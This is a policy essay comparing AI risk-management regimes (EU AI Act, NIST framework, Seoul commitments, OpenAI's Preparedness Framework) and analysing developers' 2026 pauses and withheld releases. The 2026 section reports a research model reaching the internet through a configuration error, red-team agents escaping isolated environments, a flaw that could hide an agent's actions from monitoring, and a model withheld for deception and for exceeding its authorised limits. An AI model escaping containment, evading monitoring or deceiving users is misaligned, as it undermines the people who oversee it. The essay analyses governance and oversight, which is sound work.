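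By using the term "systemic risk", the EU brought the possible loss of human control over AI within a binding law and gave a public authority the power to take a model off the market. The term sounds bureaucratic for such a danger, but financial regulators use the same dry language and can still close a bank or order it to raise billions in capital. The weaknesses of the EU's version come largely from what the legislators left out, rather than from the term itself.

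## The risk-management cycle and who decides what is acceptable

Both the high-risk tier and the EU's rules for the most capable models require companies to repeat a cycle of identifying what could go wrong, assessing how bad and how likely it is, reducing the risk and monitoring what remains. NIST and the G7 recommend similar steps. In every version, someone has to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable, usually someone who works for the company that wants to release the system.

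### Three versions of the cycle

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. Under *govern*, an organisation sets policies, trains staff, lists its AI systems and decides who is responsible for what. Under *map*, staff record a system's purpose and users, and estimate the likelihood and size of each possible benefit and harm. Under *measure*, they test the system and note any risks they cannot measure. Under *manage*, the organisation decides whether to go ahead, responds to the most serious risks and plans how to monitor the system in use. The organisation can choose which recommendations to follow and, once its governance is in place, carry out the functions in any order.

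Article 9 of the AI Act will bind providers of high-risk systems once the postponed duties apply. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks that a system's intended use poses to health, safety and fundamental rights. It must then estimate the risks from that use and from foreseeable misuse, add any that emerge after sale, and adopt measures against them. Before sale, it must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance, such as a maximum error rate. The Act does not set figures for these thresholds.

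Three of the eleven actions that the G7's Hiroshima Code lists for developers of advanced AI form a similar cycle. Developers should identify, evaluate and mitigate risks before and during deployment, using both internal and independent external tests. After release, they should look for vulnerabilities and misuse. They should adopt and publish risk-management policies.

| | What goes in | What comes out | Who signs off |
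|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Purpose, users, relevant laws, risk tolerance, test results | Documented risks, a decision on whether to proceed, a monitoring plan | Executive leadership |
| Article 9 | Intended purpose, foreseeable misuse, test results, data from use after sale | Safeguards, documentation, information for deployers | The provider, with no role specified |
| Hiroshima Code | Internal and external test results, evidence of misuse after release | Safeguards, technical documentation, public reports on capabilities and limitations | The developer, with no role specified |

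In 2022 Schuett recommended adding to Article 9 a passage on organisational responsibility similar to NIST's govern function. The legislators did not add it, although a separate article requires providers to set out the responsibilities of management and other staff.

### Following one hazard through the cycle

Suppose a developer's evaluators find that people with no training in biology can complete a dangerous laboratory protocol with a new model's help, while most of a comparison group using only a search engine fail. The developer follows the NIST framework and the Hiroshima Code and sells its models in the EU. Another company plans to use the model in a tool that marks university students' laboratory reports, which is a high-risk use because the tool evaluates learning.

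| When | Who could stop | What they would be deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer's executives | NIST's initial "go/no-go" question |
| After the alarming test | The developer's executives | Whether development or deployment should proceed |
| After adding safeguards and testing again | The developer's executives | Whether the residual risk is within the tolerance they have set |
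| Before the marking tool goes on sale | The tool's provider | Whether the tool's residual risk is acceptable under Article 9 |
| After the model's release | Staff whom the developer has made responsible for switching it off | Whether the model is behaving inconsistently with its intended use |
| After release, from outside | The European Commission for the model, a national authority for the tool | Whether to order a withdrawal or recall |

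The developer's executives could stop at three of these points, and they don't need agreement from anyone outside the company to continue. When they decide whether to train the model, they can't take account of the finding unless an earlier model gave a warning. Stopping after release is too late if the developer has published the weights.

The evaluators, who know most about the hazard, are missing from the table. NIST recommends involving independent assessors or internal experts who did not help build the system. They assess the system, but they can stop a release only if the company has given them that power.

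Once the executives have the test results, they can mitigate the risk, transfer it, avoid it or accept it under NIST's framework. They could mitigate it by training the model to refuse such requests and by filtering its answers. Transferring a risk usually means buying insurance or shifting liability by contract, which might protect the developer from lawsuits but would not protect anyone from a disease. Avoiding the risk could mean abandoning the model, so the framework allows for restraint but does not give it priority over the other three options.

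The Hiroshima Code covers this hazard more directly than the other two texts, since under it developers should consider how their systems might make biological weapons easier to develop. But it has no stage at which a developer must decide whether to continue. A developer that tests the model, adds some safeguards and publishes a report has carried out the relevant actions, however much risk remains.

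### "Judged to be acceptable"

Article 9(5) requires a provider's measures to leave a residual risk, both from each hazard and from the system as a whole, that "is judged to be acceptable". It sets no numerical threshold and does not specify who makes this judgment. Another article places the duty on the provider, so the provider judges its own system first, though an authority can disagree later.

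Schuett suggests borrowing the definition of acceptable risk in ISO/IEC Guide 51, the product safety guide that seems to have inspired Article 9. Under this definition, a risk is acceptable if society's current values permit it in the given context. He interprets those values in light of the Act's aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights to a high level, and adds that providers may also want to consider their own risk appetite. He expects providers to use their own definitions or popular ones from elsewhere until technical standards offer more guidance. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* also says that further official guidance is needed.

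Schuett's most important conclusion is that a provider must stop developing and deploying a system if it cannot reduce a risk to an acceptable level. In his reading, the provider assesses the risk, adds safeguards if it is unacceptable, and assesses it again. He acknowledges in a footnote that Article 9 does not state this duty to stop explicitly, and presents it as a logical consequence of the process. The inference is sound, since a provider that sold the system anyway would be selling a system whose risk it had judged unacceptable.

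However, Schuett was interpreting the Commission's 2021 proposal, and the legislators later added a paragraph that weakens his conclusion. Article 9 now concerns only risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. This protects companies from responsibility for things they cannot control. Read literally, it also excludes any risk with no reasonable remedy, so such a risk could not oblige anyone to stop. If the maker of the marking tool could not reliably block questions about the protocol, it might argue that the model developer was responsible for the hazard. The wording gives that argument some support, though a court could reject it as contrary to the Act's purpose.

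Legal scholars also disagree about whether a provider may weigh the cost of a safeguard against its benefit. The 2021 proposal required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. The final wording is "in as far as technically feasible", and some scholars think the change allows cost-benefit analysis.

For the biological hazard, such an analysis would depend almost entirely on a guess about how much a safeguard lowers the probability of a pandemic. Suppose a pandemic would cost €1 trillion and a better safeguard would cost €5 million. If the safeguard lowers the probability by one in 100,000, it prevents €10 million of expected harm and is worth buying. If it lowers the probability by one in a million, it prevents only €1 million and is not worth buying. Testing the model cannot show which estimate is right, so a provider could honestly reach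 either answer.

### NIST's advice to stop

The NIST framework is voluntary, but it is more explicit than Article 9 about when to stop. It advises that when a system presents unacceptable risk, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. Its examples are cases where significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present".

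Imminent or actual harm is fairly easy to recognise, but by then it may be too late to prevent much of it. The phrase about catastrophic risks, which is the one that matters for the biological hazard, has two possible meanings. If a catastrophic risk is "present" whenever a catastrophe is possible, the advice would halt a great deal of frontier development, because developers can rarely rule one out. If the catastrophe has to be sufficiently likely, someone must decide how likely. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so the executives make that decision. A company with a high enough tolerance could follow the framework without ever having to stop development.

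The advice is also easy to miss because it appears in an introductory passage about setting priorities, not in the tables of recommended outcomes for the four functions. Staff who work through the tables will find that they should decide whether to proceed and that residual risk should not exceed the organisation's tolerance, but they will not find the examples of when to stop.

NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear a risk in order to achieve its objectives. This makes sense for a shop that might lose money on a bad sales forecast. In the biological case the public would bear most of the risk, so the developer's readiness to bear it is the wrong thing to measure. NIST recognises that residual risk directly affects users and communities, but its remedy is to document the risk and inform users, which does nothing for people who have never used the model.

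### The "affirmative safety" proposal

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, propose that a regulator, rather than developers, decide how much risk is acceptable. The regulator would identify categories of large-scale risk and set a limit for each. A developer could proceed only after presenting evidence that its activities kept every risk below its limit. The proposal covers only highly capable systems that pose risks to society as a whole.

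Their illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, major cyberattacks and widespread loss of control over AI; 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions; and 1 in 1,000 for sudden economic disruption. The approach is modelled on nuclear safety, where a reactor's designer must show that serious core damage would occur less than once in 10,000 years.

In the biological example, the developer would need several kinds of evidence. It could show that skilled testers had failed to obtain the protocol from the model. It could examine the model's internal workings to check that the model was not hiding its abilities during tests. The developer might have to show that this examination was reliable by using it to pick out deceptive models from a group that all gave the same answers. It could also show that its security would stop thieves from copying the weights,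 and that it could shut the model down in an emergency.

When evidence is inconclusive, this proposal requires the developer to wait, whereas the NIST framework lets executives go ahead if they think the risk is tolerable. NIST rightly points out that being unable to measure a risk doesn't make it high or low, but a company still has to decide what to do before it knows. Wasil and colleagues strongly agree with NIST's advice to stop when risks are unacceptable, but they want a regulator to apply it.

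The proposed limits have a gap, however, because they are not tied to a period or a number of models. Suppose the limit applied to each model, companies released 50 such models a year, and each was exactly at the limit. If the risks were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe from biological weapons over 20 years would be:

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000 ≈ 1%

If the limit instead applied to the whole industry each year, the probability over the same 20 years would be about 0.02%. A regulator would have to choose between these versions before anyone could interpret the number.

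Proving that a failure rate is low enough is a bigger difficulty. Even for a simple event, such as a filter failing to block a request, a developer would need about 300,000 independent attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. Real attackers also look for attempts that testers did not think of. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research into models' internal workings could not yet add much to a safety argument, and that there were few formal guarantees for frontier systems.

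A regulator who had applied the biological limit strictly in 2024 would therefore probably have stopped frontier development. Someone who thinks the danger is real may see that as the correct result, since nobody would license a reactor whose designers could not explain it. More likely, developers under commercial pressure would fill the gaps with expert estimates, and the regulator would have to decide whose estimates to believe. That would still improve on the present arrangement in one respect, because the regulator would not profit from the release.

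### The case for leaving tolerance open

NIST argues that acceptable risk depends heavily on context. An error rate that is harmless in a film recommendation could lead to a death in a hospital. Many sectors already have their own risk limits, and NIST tells organisations to follow them and to define a reasonable tolerance themselves only where none exist. An open-ended framework can also cover new risks without being rewritten. NIST adds that trying to eliminate all risk wastes resources that an organisation could use on its most serious problems. It also notes that people can game a metric or rely on it in ways its designers did not expect.

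These are good reasons not to set one number for all AI, but weaker reasons to let each developer choose its own, since a regulator could set different limits for hospitals and film recommendations. They also apply poorly to the biological hazard, because the damage from a pandemic does not depend on the sector in which the developer sold its model, and developers of frontier models have no long-established sectoral limit to use, as hospitals and airlines do. NIST concedes that where people cannot yet specify a tolerance, a risk-management framework may not be "readily applicable". Some developers have since published their own thresholds, which fill part of the gap but leave the choice with the same companies.

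### The framework under the Trump administration

Dhiman notes that the NIST framework survived the revocation of the Biden order that had promoted it, and that several US agencies refer to it. In July 2024, NIST also published a companion profile for generative AI, which lists more than 200 suggested actions on 12 areas of risk, including access to information about biological and other weapons.

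In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. An obvious candidate for removal is the workforce diversity part of the govern function, which recommends that a diverse team inform decisions about risk. In August 2026 NIST's website still described the revision as in progress.

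The order does not require NIST to delete risk tolerance or the advice to stop, so both could survive the revision. Under a voluntary framework of this kind, the administration can change which harms NIST tells companies to look for, but companies still decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

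## Capability thresholds and promises not to proceed

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, AI companies promised to decide in advance how much risk would be too much, and not to develop or release a model whose risk exceeded that limit. This is the strongest promise of restraint in the international instruments on AI risk, because it covers training as well as release and the companies acknowledged that safeguards may not be enough.

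### The eight clauses

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, reproduces all eight clauses. Under clause I, companies assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Under clause II, they set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They check whether a model has crossed or is approaching a threshold, explain how they chose the thresholds, and give examples of intolerable situations. Their home governments contribute "as appropriate".

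Clause III covers the safeguards that will keep risks within the thresholds. Clause IV contains the promise not to proceed. If a model reaches a threshold, the company will continue only if it assesses that the residual risk would stay below that threshold. "In the extreme", it will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risk that low.

The other clauses support these four. Companies commit to improving their methods over time (V), assigning responsibilities and resources (VI), and publishing how they are carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information (VII). They also commit to explaining how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks and checking compliance (VIII).

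Clause IV can stop a training run, which neither the AI Act's risk tiers nor its bans can do. But the company sets the threshold, assesses the risk and decides whether to stop, and the text includes no penalty for going ahead.

A less obvious weakness is that the introduction allows the companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve, provided that they publish their reasons. Read literally, those approaches include the promise not to proceed, in clause IV. The only fixed requirement is the outcome that companies "effectively identify, assess and manage risks". A company could therefore drop clause IV, publish an explanation and still claim to honour the commitments. The wording favours this literal reading, although one could reply that the drafters meant to allow better methods, not to let companies abandon the central promise, as most readers probably assumed in 2024.

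### What a threshold measures

The Seoul text lets companies define thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk, or by safeguards and the setting in which people use the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from capabilities and is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each.

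| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
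| AI self-improvement | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI can therefore end the halt by doing this work itself.

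Some of these thresholds are easier to measure than others. Evaluators can check a model against the one-fifth figure for self-improvement, but to apply the Critical threshold for cybersecurity they must decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended those systems must be. OpenAI combines test results with "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Whether OpenAI will release a model that has crossed a capability threshold depends on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, for which the framework gives no figure. OpenAI can test whether a model has reached the point where precautions are required, but the decision to proceed rests on a judgement about the remaining risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, company leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them.

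OpenAI also chooses which dangers to track. It removed persuasion from the 2025 version of its framework, saying the risk did not meet its criteria, and left it to other company policies. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must address.

Another clause allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The Seoul promise has no such exception. There is a case for one, since withholding a model prevents less harm if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If all developers observed the last condition, two of them could not take turns lowering their standards,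 because the one with weaker safeguards could not use the other to justify relaxing them further.

### The EU's rule on acceptance

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice has a similar rule for developers of models with systemic risk. For each risk, a signatory defines measurable tiers based mainly on capabilities, including at least one that its model has not reached. If tiers do not suit the risk, it uses other criteria. It explains in its framework how it will use these tiers or criteria to decide whether risks are acceptable. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. If it does not, or foresees that they will soon become unacceptable, it must act before proceeding, for example by adding safeguards and reassessing the model, restricting access, or withholding or recalling the model.

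The signatory must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and weaknesses in its safeguards. Suppose a developer will not accept a model if more than half of untrained testers can complete a dangerous laboratory protocol with its help. Without a margin, a model passes if 45% of testers succeed. With a margin of ten percentage points, the developer would have to act at 40%, so the same model would fail. One reason for such a margin is that users may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities, which is why OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

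As in Seoul, the developer decides what is acceptable, but here it must justify its decision to the AI Office. A signatory that ignored the rule would also find it hard to cite the code as proof that it complies with the AI Act. This gives the promise not to proceed some connection to enforceable law.

### Who published a framework

The companies promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined the original 16 just before the summit (MLex, 2025). METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks the published policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025), the December edition of its comparison, lists 12 companies with published policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

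Ten months after the deadline for publishing, METR's list included 12 of the 20 signatories, or 60%. The missing eight were 01.ai, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, which include all three Chinese signatories. Some of the eight may not have been developing frontier models, the only models the commitments apply to, but they had all promised to publish.

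The count is better evidence about the promise to publish than about the promise to stop, because vague thresholds count the same as precise ones and a company that has published nothing may still have internal limits. Outsiders cannot check those limits, so they cannot tell what two-fifths of the signatories mean by "intolerable."

### The thresholds that governments did not set

At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds for frontier AI, including thresholds for when a model's capabilities would pose a severe risk without safeguards. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives help with building biological and chemical weapons as an example, and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports another, a model's ability to evade human oversight. China attended the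 ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement, although a Chinese company had signed the industry commitments the day before.

Ministers from 27 nations and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for AI risk, but did not say what any government would do if a company crossed one. Computer Weekly's headline, *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*, overstated this agreement. Shared thresholds would still have given outsiders a standard for judging companies' own thresholds. Governments had agreed on none by the end of the Paris summit, where the host government put more emphasis on investment and innovation.

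The failure to agree on a threshold also weakened the industry promise. Clause II says company thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party. Without an agreed threshold, this clause requires little, and a company can set a lenient limit without violating it.

### Pauses and withheld releases in 2026

Several developers' decisions in 2026 tested these promises. The table gives the main cause of each decision, as far as company statements and press reports show it.

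| Date | Decision | Main cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its unconditional pledge to pause | Competition | No general duty to pause when rivals are close behind |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses work on Astra that lacks stricter controls | Written threshold | Release on 3 September with restricted cyber functions |
| August | OpenAI pauses some frontier training | Incident, reinforced by the threshold | Largest run restarts on 28 August |
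| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Incident | Training resumes on 1 October |
| September | OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Failure in internal alignment tests | No new release date |
| November | Anthropic delays initial training of new models by six weeks | Safety work, unrelated to any incident according to Anthropic | Later start |

#### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, had committed the company to pausing training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors.

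No incident or test result prompted the change. The argument for it is that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. The argument is serious, but it applies most strongly in a close race, when developers are also under the most pressure to cut corners. Accepting it would therefore suspend the promise in the circumstances where people most wanted it to hold. Anthropic had signed the Seoul commitments, and clause IV makes no exception for competition. Whether Anthropic broke that promise or merely changed its "approach" depends on how one reads the introduction to the commitments.

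#### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's treatment of its GPT-6 Astra model is the best evidence that a written threshold can slow a developer. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in the unreleased model. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever it worked as an agent.

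Astra had taken no part in the July attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not yet know whether the model had reached the threshold. It took precautions because of that uncertainty, which is broadly what one would expect from riskification in Corry's sense. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. The European Commission formally requested information only later, so its requests cannot explain the decision either.

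On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known security flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a browser's protected environment and ran commands on the underlying computer.

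OpenAI announced in the same post that its safeguards were sufficient for release. In tests that used tricks to get round these safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Further layers of monitoring were meant to catch prohibited requests that Astra didn't refuse. Only a small group of testers would initially have access to the most advanced cyber functions. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

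OpenAI released the model 27 days after the first warning. The rule worked as written, since OpenAI found a danger, delayed the model, strengthened its safeguards and restricted the riskiest functions. But OpenAI also set the threshold, tested the model and approved the safeguards itself, and its highest danger level delayed the product by only a few weeks. The episode shows that a threshold can produce precautions, but not that OpenAI would have kept the model back if the safeguards had proved harder to build.

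OpenAI had also expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that a revision was under way, but two months later the April 2025 version still defined Critical. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the report was right, OpenAI weakened the group responsible for assessing catastrophic risks just before its most important decision about such a risk.

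By late October, OpenAI was selling a second Critical model. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the cheaper model to all users of its main paid plans, with the protections it had built for Astra. OpenAI's example of work for Terra was copying details from invoices into accounting software. Within eight weeks, a label meant for an unprecedented danger applied to an ordinary office product. This is the clearest sign of normalization in the 2026 record, although it would be a welcome result if the safeguards are as good as OpenAI believes.

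#### Pauses after incidents

The broader pauses in training had a different cause. OpenAI halted some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack to secure its research systems, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI named both the attack and the early evidence about Astra as grounds for concern. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, linked the pause to the escape of an unreleased model. The attack and the Astra evidence came only weeks apart, so their effects are hard to separate, but the work done during the pause mostly addressed weaknesses that the attack had exposed. Constantin reported that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing needs.

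The attack also exposed a problem with testing for capability thresholds. A developer may have to remove a model's safeguards to find out whether it has crossed the threshold that requires them. To find out how dangerous a model could be, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains that OpenAI's production safeguards were off during the Hugging Face attack for this kind of reason.

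In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how the company then set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their isolated environments and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

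OpenAI announced on 23 October that it was resuming frontier AI training. The day before, METR and the safety group Redwood Research had disclosed further weaknesses from an earlier review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company therefore decided both when to stop and when it was safe to continue.

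#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to the Seoul promise. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the model did not meet safety standards. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some respects but fell short on staying within its authorised limits and telling users what it had done. It had also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in some tests.

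OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished product, shortly before its annual developer conference because it could not make the model safe enough in time. The model had failed an internal standard for alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. This was real restraint, but a capability threshold did not prompt it, since the earlier Astra had already reached Critical and was on the market. Growing scrutiny of AI companies after the summer's incidents may have contributed to the decision, but the test results are enough to explain it. OpenAI has not abandoned the model for good, and has since described it as one of the models it holds back when it needs more time.

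### New thresholds since the pauses

OpenAI has begun to require evidence at earlier stages. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's aspiration was for these documents to amount to a safety case, a structured argument of the kind that nuclear operators have to make. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before public release. This resembles the affirmative safety proposal of Wasil and colleagues, except that they wanted a regulator to judge the evidence.

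On 30 November, OpenAI revived the idea of shared thresholds, which governments had dropped. It proposed that the leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities, and that each prove that its safeguards are adequate before crossing the next threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods and human capabilities improved. Common rules would also keep cautious companies from being at a competitive disadvantage, which addresses the argument behind Anthropic's change of policy. According to Ziua News' *OpenAI propune limite pentru dezvoltarea superinteligenței artificiale* (2026), OpenAI said it would rather never create superintelligence than build it in a way that took control of the future from humanity.

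The proposed measure is *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and one that always gave it one in four would have a lower, and therefore better, perplexity of 4. The measure is precise, but developers who divide text into tokens differently, or test on different texts, can get different figures for equally good models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that comparison between laboratories is difficult and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify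 the figures OpenAI has published for its own models.

For the first threshold, developers would have to prove that they can still monitor their models adequately. OpenAI's reason, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), is that more capable models are harder to monitor. Like the Seoul commitments, the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

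On the same day, Anthropic announced a six-week delay in starting to train new frontier models. It denied that any incident had caused the delay. Nine months earlier, it had removed its unconditional duty to pause. A company can evidently delay training without a written threshold, but outsiders then cannot know what would make it wait longer than six weeks.

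## Proportionality clauses and the direction in which they push

EU law uses proportionality to test what public authorities do. If the European Commission made a developer delay training for six weeks, it would have to show that the delay was proportionate. Anthropic did not have to justify its own six-week delay to a court. International AI texts mostly use proportionality to mean *risk scaling*, in which duties become heavier as the risk grows. Risk scaling often leaves governments and companies free to do little, even though it sounds more favorable to strict rules than the legal test does. Companies can use the legal test to challenge rules, but EU courts have upheld severe restrictions under it.

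### The legal test

The Court of First Instance set out the usual form of the proportionality test in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), a judgment about antibiotics in animal feed. A measure must be appropriate and necessary for achieving a legitimate aim. If several measures would work, the authority must choose the least onerous. The measure's disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim.

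Suppose the Commission ordered a developer to withdraw a model that helps novices make a pathogen more contagious. The order would be appropriate if it reduced access to that help, which is doubtful once the weights are public. It would be necessary if no lighter measure, such as blocking questions about virology, was as effective. It would not be excessive if the added protection justified the losses to the developer and its customers. This test does not apply to the developer's own decision to release the model.

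### The clauses in AI texts

| Text | Wording | Who adjusts what |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, agreed by 28 countries and the EU (2023) | "pro-innovation and proportionate governance and regulatory approach" | Governments adjust their regulation |
| G7 Hiroshima Code (2023) | "commensurate to the level of risk" | Developers adjust their monitoring after release |
| OECD Principles (2019) | "based on their roles, the context, and their ability to act" | Developers and operators adjust their risk management |
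| Council of Europe convention (2024) | "graduated and differentiated" | States adjust their laws and other measures |

The Council of Europe's wording is the only one of the four in a binding treaty. States must grade their measures by the "severity and probability" of harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) reproduces a draft in which the clause had its own article, headed "Risk-based approach". The negotiators therefore meant that measures should scale with risk, rather than the proportionality test that courts apply.

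The Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report on the convention leaves each state to balance the competing interests, taking account of its "national agenda for artificial intelligence". The state must still protect human rights, but the clause does not specify how severe or probable a harm must be before a voluntary guideline is no longer enough.

### Why such clauses may favour permission

The costs of a safeguard are near-term and fairly certain. A developer can add up the engineers' salaries, the extra computing power and the revenue it would lose by launching later. Nobody can produce comparable figures for a pandemic that has not happened, so an official who weighs a safeguard's costs against its benefits will find much better evidence for the costs.

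The party that wants a limit usually has to justify it. In 2013 the Commission restricted the pesticide fipronil to protect bees. BASF, which sold it, challenged the restriction in court and won in 2018. According to the General Court of the European Union's *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions introduced at EU level in 2013* (2018), the Commission had failed to compare the consequences of acting with those of not acting. BASF could win on that ground without proving that fipronil was safe for bees.

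The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to justify the risks they accept, so critics would overstate their case if they said that no AI text requires a developer to justify going ahead. But signatories do not need an authority's agreement before they train or release a model, so a release goes ahead even if the authority is unsure.

The industry's reaction is weaker evidence. *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* notes that industry has celebrated the AI Act's risk-based approach. Companies might welcome it because they expect light duties, but they might also value knowing in advance which products the law covers.

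### A €50 million safeguard

Suppose a safeguard costs €50 million and would reliably prevent a catastrophe that would cost €1 trillion. It pays for itself if the probability of the catastrophe is at least:

€50 million ÷ €1 trillion = 0.00005 = 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000

If the safeguard worked only half the time, the break-even probability would double to 0.01%.

Someone still has to show whether the real probability is above or below the threshold, even though a threshold this low seems to favor precaution. Suppose the evidence leaves a 40% chance that the probability is 1 in 1,000 and a 60% chance that it is 1 in 1,000,000. That evidence would lead to different results under different rules of proof.

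| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| The regulator must show that the risk is probably above break-even | No safeguard |
| The regulator must be 95% sure that it is above break-even | No safeguard |
| The developer must show that the risk is probably below break-even | No safeguard |
| The developer must be 95% sure that it is below break-even | Safeguard |
| Nobody has the burden, and officials compare the average expected harm with the cost | Safeguard |

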